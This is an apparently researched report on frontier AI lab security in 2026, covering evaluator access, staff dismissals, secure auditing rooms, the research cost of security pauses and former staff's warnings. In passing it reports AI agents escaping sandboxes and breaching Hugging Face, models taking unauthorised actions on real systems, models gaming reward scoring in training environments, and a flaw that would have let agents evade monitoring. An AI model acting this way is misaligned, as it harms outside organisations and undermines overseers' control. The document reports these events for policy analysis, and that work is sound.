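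OpenAI gave less time to a separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach. It first allowed three outside researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people.

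In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the six team members received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks these redactions are justified.

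Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Even evaluators with deep access may be unable to publish much of what they see. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take its conclusions partly on trust.

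### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published principles for outside assessors that month, which included time to fix problems before findings are published. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms quoted by thezvi and reported by Mother Jones.

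| Evaluator | Main access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
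| Transluce (six weeks) | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Model internals, for interpretability work | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI shows that a lab can give outsiders the access they need for interpretability research. But Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, which is closer to contract research than to an audit.

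Critics objected most to the limits on contact with employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

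OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said no standards exist yet for such assessments. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had already called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should see.

Keeping assessors out of Slack protects algorithmic secrets but does almost nothing to protect the weights. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from an employee discussion forum. The restriction also means that assessors, like Dr Chen in the earlier example, can ask only about problems they already suspect.

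Labs have some reason to be careful about giving evaluators access. Reuters reported that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on site with a lab's own devices, as in the summer pilot, keeps most of the lab's data off an evaluator's systems.

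Protecting the weights doesn't have to prevent a serious audit. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, argued in a framework published with 47 co-authors that credible audits depend on deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This is compatible with Brundage's view that almost no uses of AI require direct access to the weights. An auditor checking whether a lab follows its own safety rules needs records, code and candid interviews more than a copy of the model.

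### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who talk to outside evaluators may also clash with their lab over secrecy. In September 2026, OpenAI's security team questioned three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company dismissed them a week later. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gave both sides' accounts.

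OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model architectures to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the encrypted app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it dismissed the three.

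The three researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had allegedly mishandled. Korbak was on the team OpenAI had assigned to work with METR, and had raised concerns that METR would not get enough access. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' written reasoning visible to people, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to the press.

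Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

The published accounts don't settle who is right. If Wang's account is accurate, a permission that expired automatically would have prevented the mistake. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but dismissals that involve contact with an outsider could plausibly make other employees more guarded, even in interviews OpenAI has approved. He wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also make it easier for a company to show that someone had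 broken them.

### Secure reading rooms

Volkov and colleagues proposed giving auditors full access to a model in a guarded room, like those for staff on an isolated network, where they could work freely but could not take out paper or storage devices. The proposal responded to the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and, in January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks happened after the developers had shared the models with outsiders.

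They also suggested a milder alternative, a locked-down laptop that has no working ports and only displays work running on the lab's machines. Software could lock it remotely if the auditor's behaviour looked suspicious. The laptop would let the auditor work elsewhere, but it wouldn't prevent them from photographing the screen.

A reading room suits interpretability because an auditor can study activations without exporting them. The lab or host institution would have to connect the room to enough computing power to run the model. Volkov and colleagues believed that such rooms could be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI researchers, but left the analysis for later. They did not estimate how much productivity auditors would lose, but mentioned possibilities from 20 percent to a factor of ten. In a six-week assessment of 30 working days, a 20 percent loss would leave an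 auditor with 24 days' worth of work, and a tenfold slowdown would leave three.

A reading room where people are searched at the door could make a lab more willing to share its weights with auditors. It would do little to persuade the lab to show them its architectures or internal messages, because auditors can remember what they read. To protect those, labs have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on rules such as the cooling-off periods in OpenAI's November protocols.

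## What OpenAI and Anthropic say their 2026 security work cost

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how security work had interrupted their training and research. Both had stopped some training and moved staff to security. The companies are describing their own conduct, but their accounts are closer to direct evidence of lost research than anything from other industries.

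### OpenAI, July to October

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI traced that month's breach of Hugging Face to its own agents, which had escaped their sandboxes during cybersecurity tests.

That day, OpenAI shut down its training container service, which ran code in isolated packages. It also paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, though models could still answer questions in text. OpenAI soon brought back a restricted version of the service, but the amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their experiments to work with it.

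OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

More restrictions followed on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a pause on all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It repeated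 this eight days later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which adds that OpenAI had redirected staff to security, safety and alignment but does not give the number.

The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The hold delayed the large run by 39 days if OpenAI was ready to start it on 20 July, and by less if it was not.

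OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. Training resumed without live internet access. This pause was shorter than the summer one, but it may have disrupted more work per day if researchers also lost models they were using as assistants.

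The two pauses stopped reinforcement learning on some of OpenAI's most advanced models for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or roughly a third of the time. The share of OpenAI's research that stopped was smaller, because much other work continued.

### Anthropic, April to August

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes a company-wide hardening effort that its security team started in early April, before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the company's older access controls and monitoring could not handle. Where necessary, the effort took priority over other work, "including research".

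Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

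Anthropic did not say how long the 150 engineers stayed, but if all of them had stayed for twelve weeks, they would have spent about 35 years of working time on the effort. Moving product engineers mostly delays products. The number of researchers who were moved would be a better measure of lost research, but Anthropic did not publish it.

In the same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules it uses to train its models, for roughly a month. Staff had been building environments faster than the company could check them, and some of the environments let a model score well by cheating. During the freeze, teams could not add new tasks to production runs, and Anthropic asked them to test and fix their existing environments instead. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and put them back only after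 they were fixed.

Anthropic stopped more work after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It disclosed the access on 30 July. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that pausing some training environments gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

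By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated version of the software that detects escape attempts.

### Temporary and lasting costs

The table sorts what the labs described into the five kinds of productivity loss.

| Loss | Temporary | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
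| Waiting | OpenAI's training pauses and the move to secure environments; Anthropic's freeze and paused environments | Checks that new workloads and training environments must pass |
| Experiments that cannot run | Tool-using runs, until OpenAI found a secure way to run them | Frontier training on the live web at OpenAI; cyber evaluations with internet access at Anthropic, except by special arrangement |
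| Less exchange between teams | None reported | None reported |
| Staff time | Engineers and researchers moved to security; rebuilding of environments | Answering alerts and reviewing flagged work |
| Computing power | Training runs used to test new safeguards | Monitoring, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent of the inference it covers |

The pauses got most of the press coverage, but the continuing costs could add up to more over several years. A lab that lost four weeks of work once would lose about 8 percent of one year's research. A permanent 3 percent slowdown would cost more than that within three years. (Both figures are illustrative.)

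Some of the temporary interruptions may also recur. OpenAI halted work in July because of an attack, in August because of a new model's abilities and in September because of a configuration error, and any of these could happen again with a later model. OpenAI may also have more repairs to make. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during their summer pilot, including one that would have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

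The ongoing security work could require more resources or fewer. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, which would free staff but use more computing power. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss, so researchers will probably have to fix more environments before using them.

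Neither lab reported that its teams shared fewer ideas. The measures they described mostly restrict machines, accounts and models, so they may have had little effect on conversation. A drop in idea sharing would also be the hardest loss for either company to notice.

Some of the staff time went on maintenance that was already overdue. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because this could teach the model to hide its thinking, but it found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and, while investigating, found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. OpenAI president Greg Brockman argued in *The Defender's Window* that every company's "tech debt", meaning old shortcuts in its code and systems, hides significant security flaws. Clearing up tech debt takes time away from research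 now but may save researchers time later, so counting all of those hours as lost would overstate the delay to research.

### What happened to the chips

Neither lab said how many research hours or experiments it lost, or what percentage of its research that was. But OpenAI published figures for one week of computing use, which help show how much of the August restriction it could work around.

In the week after 7 August, the number of GPUs (AI chips) allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These numbers are enough to work out how large the Astra work had been. If *A* is the earlier allocation to Astra-class models and *B* is the earlier allocation to all the others, then:

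0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

So *B* was about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total. The restriction took about 15 percent of all these chips away from Astra. Other experiments took up about 13 of those 15 percentage points, so the overall allocation fell by only about 2 percent.

The amount of research lost depends on how valuable the replacement experiments were. If they were as valuable as the Astra work they replaced, the loss was about 2 percent of the research done on these chips. If they were half as valuable, it was about 9 percent, and if they were worthless, 15 percent. Their value probably varied a lot between projects. A researcher comparing two training methods could have learned nearly as much from an older model, but one studying a behaviour that appeared only in Astra could not have.

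The week is also a poor baseline for the 59.2 percent fall. OpenAI had already cut reinforcement learning after 20 July, and most of the Astra-class computing between then and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI described the earlier drop as sharp but gave no percentage for it in the text.

Other measures of activity went up. An OpenAI chart highlighted by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from around $160 in July to roughly $600 by late August, while the restrictions were in force. Willison's best guess was that staff had just gained access to Astra. If so, some of the rise may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work.

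OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter in August does not rule out a loss either. The average probably excluded any researcher whose experiments had all stopped, and it might have been even higher without the restrictions.

### Theft, containment and alignment

Most of the stoppages were meant to contain models, so they are weak evidence of how much preventing theft slows research. OpenAI also announced stronger weight protections and encryption on 7 August, and later said it was further controlling access to weights. It did not say how much these steps slowed anyone down. They may account for only a small part of the delay, since a lab can encrypt its weights and let fewer people open them without halting a training run for weeks.

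Anthropic's hardening effort in April is more relevant to weight security. To protect itself from well-resourced attackers, the company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data. The same engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of their time went towards protecting weights.

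Some of the delays would have happened even on a perfectly secure network. OpenAI held back its largest run partly to gather evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and respond to human oversight. Anthropic's freeze was mainly an attempt to stop models from learning to cheat. The one exact figure its post gives for lost training is also unrelated to theft. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its scoring.

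According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI described its measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable, not simply as a response to the Hugging Face breach. The company might have introduced some of them later in the year anyway, in which case the breach affected the timing of the spending more than the amount.

### Did the September releases show that little was lost?

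OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large run. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman called the model a "generational leap", and OpenAI said it came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. Anthropic had also released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, which Willison (2026) compared with Astra that week.

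It is reasonable to conclude that the pauses did not cripple either lab, but harder to conclude that they had little effect. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have come out. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so any delay to those versions would not have been visible in September. Fable 5.1 is also weak evidence about the effect of Anthropic's August pauses, because a model released so soon afterwards had probably finished most of its training before the pauses began.

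### Reasons to publicise the sacrifice

Both companies stood to gain from saying they had slowed down. OpenAI published its admission a day after ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied dissolving the team. It was also preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and its agents had just attacked another company. Evidence that it would give up research time for safety could reassure regulators, customers and its own staff.

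Anthropic was asking the whole industry to agree on a verifiable way to pace AI development. It defined pacing within a company as putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and gave its own pauses as examples. Other companies might take the request more seriously if those pauses looked like a larger sacrifice.

The companies also had reasons to understate the cost. Investors may not like hearing that a company's most important research is running late, and if a company admits a delay, its competitors learn that they have a chance to catch up. It is therefore hard to say whether "great cost" is an exaggeration. The dates of the pauses are more trustworthy, because many employees would have known whether a training run had stopped and when it restarted.

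## Staff claims that labs chose speed over security

For years before the pauses of 2026, some OpenAI employees complained that the company would not slow down for security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, made the best-known version of this complaint and extended it to most leading American labs. The complaint is that security was weak, that leaders knew this, and that they accepted it because better security would have slowed research. The evidence for weak security at OpenAI is good, and several accounts agree that warnings reached its leaders. The claim about research speed has less support, because most of the people who made it were inferring their leaders' reasons.

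### The memo and the dismissal

In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". It warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to three people quoted in the Reuters report that The Indian Express carried. Later that year, after the outside hacker had taken details about GPT-4 from internal messages, he gave the memo to some board members. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023. It did not tell the police because executives believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024).

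Reuters gave the memo's title and subject but did not say which measures it proposed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's leaders turned down specific measures or disagreed with a general warning.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to Jackson, he said on a podcast that the company had fired him after he took his security concerns to the board. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reported that he was dismissed for leaking internal secrets and that he considered the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois denied that his concerns had led to his departure. In remarks reported in Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), she said the company shared his commitment to security but disagreed with what he had since said about its work.

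Both accounts fit the order of events, and both could be partly true. OpenAI could have dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak and also been less forgiving because he had gone to the board. After the dismissal, he had a grievance against OpenAI, and the company had a reason to play down his criticism. But he wrote the memo while he still worked there, so he did not invent his concerns after losing his job.

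### What "Lock Down the Labs" says

Aschenbrenner published his criticism in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that most leading American labs rejected even basic measures "if they have any cost or require any prioritization of security". By basic measures he meant the standards of a secretive hedge fund, or those Google applies to customer data, which would still not stop a determined state. He thought private companies could meet these standards because quantitative trading firms kept their secrets, even though employees had told him they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

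He also wrote that whenever labs face hard choices about security, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail over the national interest". Commercial interests include early product releases, low spending and easy recruitment as well as fast research, so this claim is broader than the one about research speed.

Third, Aschenbrenner claimed that algorithmic secrets mattered more than weights at the time. He thought China would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them, but that labs needed to start work immediately on protecting future weights because this would take years. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs could see the most important secrets, while perhaps only dozens at each lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. Much of what he wanted in 2024 would therefore have restricted what researchers could tell each other, rather than who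 could access the weights.

Aschenbrenner's evidence is strongest on how weak security was. He cited the indictment of a Google engineer named Ding, who allegedly copied source code into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology on China's behalf. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI lab, so the case suggested that a simple trick could get past even the best defences. He also cited Google DeepMind's safety framework, which he read as placing the company at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is better evidence than a rumour, since a company gains little from describing its own security as basic.

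Other parts of the chapter rest on hearsay. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China downloads the American labs' research every night, but Andreessen called this his own assumption. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them.

Aschenbrenner didn't support his claims about the labs' motives with any example of a lab refusing a proposed security measure, and he had worked at only one of the labs he described. He also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the public can't check the prediction because anyone who stole the breakthroughs would have no reason to disclose it.

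### How weak was security?

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony, given under oath, is the most specific public statement about weights by a named former employee.

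The number of people matters because a thief needs only one of them. Suppose 300 people can take the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping a thief or losing control of their account. The chance that at least one does so is then about 26 percent a year. If only 20 people can take them, which is the limit RAND suggested for making copies, it falls to 2 percent. (The individual risk is an illustration.)

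In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that access to weights required approval from more than one person. This is consistent with Saunders's claim that engineers could get around the controls. He had also left four months earlier, so OpenAI might have fixed the problems by June.

A former OpenAI researcher made a similar claim to Gladstone AI, a company that advises US federal agencies. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes the researcher describing two security flaws. One gave access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy them off the lab's servers without detection. The researcher said that security staff and managers knew about the flaws but left them open for months, and he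 did not know whether anyone had fixed them since.

Harris and Harris also repeated a much bigger claim from their earlier interviews, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They named no lab, date or stolen model, so the claim remains unsupported.

By 2026, former employees were no longer the only source of evidence of weak security. OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandboxes, and researchers from Hacktron had reached its code. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report from September, said outside researchers had also found bugs that exposed employees' internal messages. A letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) argued that OpenAI's answers to his questions revealed significant errors, including improper sandboxing. These problems make the earlier warnings more believable, though they do not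 prove that anyone could have taken the weights.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

The five people who spoke to Reuters said some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to the report in The Indian Express, employees took these concerns to top executives and the board. Aschenbrenner's memo reached some directors in 2023, and Gladstone's source said managers knew about the two flaws.

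Months before the breach of Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. The New York Times saw these emails, which are better evidence than recollections after the breach would be. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said the company added no new security protocols. It isn't clear from the report in DT Next whether the Times saw the replies or only heard about them.

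The word "leaders" may also be too broad. OpenAI employees told the newspaper that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved. Aschenbrenner and Saunders left before Stuckey joined in October 2024, so their complaints are about earlier decisions.

Leaders can also disbelieve a warning. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a security official at one unnamed lab was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own work. The official apparently assumed that a thief would reveal what they had stolen. Where leaders reason this way, weak security may come from misjudging the threat rather than accepting it for the sake of speed.

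Harris and Harris thought this kind of misjudgement was common. They wrote that most lab executives underestimated how effective state espionage can be, and that the labs received no regular threat intelligence from the government. A former OpenAI researcher told them they were wrong about OpenAI. In his view, its leaders knew that China had probably penetrated the company and didn't care, because the government would barely punish them for poor security, while they would lose their power if they fell behind. He added that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of what the leaders were thinking.

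### Was research speed the reason?

Saunders gave the most direct testimony on this question when a senator asked whether companies rewarded safety work or racing to market. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), the published record of the hearing, he answered that one of OpenAI's goals was called "maintaining research velocity". He said the company was reluctant to take security measures that would create extra work for researchers or slow them down by making them use a more secure system.

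His account is stronger than a guess about what leaders think, because he described a goal the organisation had named and how it affected security decisions. But he gave no example of a rejected system and didn't say how much delay any system would have caused, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI refused small delays or only large ones.

Will DePue, another OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2026. In a post on X quoted in The Indian Express, he wrote that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His account is more recent than Saunders's, but it is a general judgement about AI leaders, and the quoted passage doesn't describe a decision. "Velocity" could refer to the speed of product releases as well as research.

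Some of these claims may have more to do with product releases than with research. In the New York Times report, the executives were worried about a release date, and the employees were worried about monitoring tests, not theft. Some of the Reuters sources said employees left talks with management believing that it cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, but the sources did not distinguish between keeping up in research and keeping up in product releases.

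The kind of security work a lab neglected also matters. A rule that makes researchers ask for permission slows them down every time it applies. Fixing a flaw in an access system takes security engineers' time, but researchers may never notice the change. If OpenAI left such a flaw open for months, a shortage of engineers or poor management might explain it better than a wish to avoid slowing research.

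Security checks on internal tools would have slowed researchers more directly. Three of the Reuters sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of tools such as its sandboxes. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and OpenAI did not always test the changes for security problems. Testing every change would have made some researchers wait. OpenAI may have skipped tests to avoid that delay, but none of the sources described such a decision.

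Labs can also neglect security without anyone choosing speed, because successful prevention is hard to see. At the same Senate hearing, David Evan Harris, who had worked at Facebook, recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams that prevent harm because their members could never show impact in a performance review. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google, said safety and ethics work made promotion harder. Both were talking about other kinds of safety work, but security engineers could face the same problem, since their best result is that nothing is stolen.

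Other staff may have wanted speed for patriotic reasons. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that people in the industry often said they didn't want to take time for safety and security because China would catch up. That supports the claim that they wanted to protect research speed, but not Aschenbrenner's view that they put commercial interests above national ones.

### How independent are the witnesses?

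All of these people had reasons for speaking, which doesn't make them wrong but does affect how much each account can prove.

| Account | Basis | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Worked at OpenAI; relied partly on others for his claims about other labs | OpenAI dismissed him; he argues that protection against states requires government help |
| Saunders | Three years at OpenAI; testified under oath | Resigned after losing faith in the company; was asking Congress to regulate AI |
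| DePue | Worked at OpenAI until April 2026 | Gave a general opinion and described no decision |
| Five Reuters sources | Familiar with OpenAI's practices | Anonymous, so readers don't know their roles |
| Gladstone's sources | Current and former lab staff, among others | Mostly anonymous; Gladstone's report sets out how to run a government-backed AI project |
| Two New York Times sources | Raised their concerns with executives by email | Anonymous; the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright |

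Several accounts agree, but some may come from the same people. One researcher told Gladstone about a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Aschenbrenner's memo has almost the same title. One may have inspired the other, so they can't be counted as separate evidence of Chinese spying. Readers also can't tell whether the flaws described in Gladstone's 2025 report were the ones Saunders described to the Senate in 2024.

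Aschenbrenner and Saunders had also worked on the same team, Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Its co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, saying OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and other preparations for its next models. Members of a small team are likely to share information and opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Leike also later joined Anthropic, a competitor.

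Other staff may have kept quiet for reasons unrelated to security. Saunders testified that when he resigned, departing OpenAI employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. People who were satisfied with OpenAI's security also had little reason to speak publicly, so nobody can estimate from these accounts what share of staff agreed with those who spoke out.

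### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI says that it takes security seriously and has kept improving it. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), published six months after the Senate hearing, announced that OpenAI would raise its maximum reward for reporting a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. It also said that the security company SpecterOps was continually simulating attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, and that OpenAI was using AI agents to detect real attacks.

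These measures mostly cost money. An outside team can test a company's defences without delaying its researchers, at least until the team finds a problem. The programme is therefore evidence that OpenAI was investing in security, but not evidence against the charge that the company avoided measures that would slow research.

The "information tenting" rules that OpenAI applied to o1 in 2024 are better evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim, because they hindered some staff. They contradict its most sweeping version, that labs rejected even basic measures if they had any drawback at all, although they may have come after the events he had in mind. OpenAI was also using them to protect algorithmic secrets, which he considered the more urgent task.

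OpenAI accepted much larger delays in 2026. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person quoted in The Indian Express. The company told Reuters that it now regularly reviews its internal tools and has restricted access to sensitive work. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

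Those actions came after a public disaster, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI weighed speed against security before it. A company that had always valued security might have responded the same way as one that had neglected it until the consequences became too serious. Drew Pusateri, another spokesperson, partly conceded the criticism when he told the New York Times that the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

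OpenAI has treated outside researchers unevenly. According to DT Next, Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the company's vulnerabilities, but later apologised. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 and the Objective-See Foundation $500. The foundation had found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Its report stalled in the official reward programme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted people he knew at OpenAI.

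In November 2026, after Reuters asked for comment on the staff warnings, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint". The company would work with Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, and pay up to $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to the post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The timing suggests OpenAI may have brought the announcement forward because of the article, though it could have planned the work long before.

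### What about other labs?

The best-known named witnesses all worked at OpenAI. Saunders said the whole industry was under pressure to develop quickly, and DePue wrote about AI leaders in general, but neither described a decision at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times that the company's problems were in some sense specific to it, though he thought other labs were not much better.

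Gladstone spoke to insiders at Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its 2024 investigation, conducted in coordination with the US State Department. It heard about staff working on laptops in Starbucks and running experiments on models without proper supervision. It would not name the labs involved, to protect its sources, so these accounts can neither implicate nor clear a particular company. Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that safety had always been a core part of its work. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond, and the State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not represent the government's views.

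In 2023, Google DeepMind told US lawmakers that it was rethinking how it published and shared research because of concerns about China. Publishing less can slow a lab's own researchers because they get fewer comments and corrections from outsiders. So before Aschenbrenner published his essay, at least one OpenAI competitor was considering a security measure that could slow its research.

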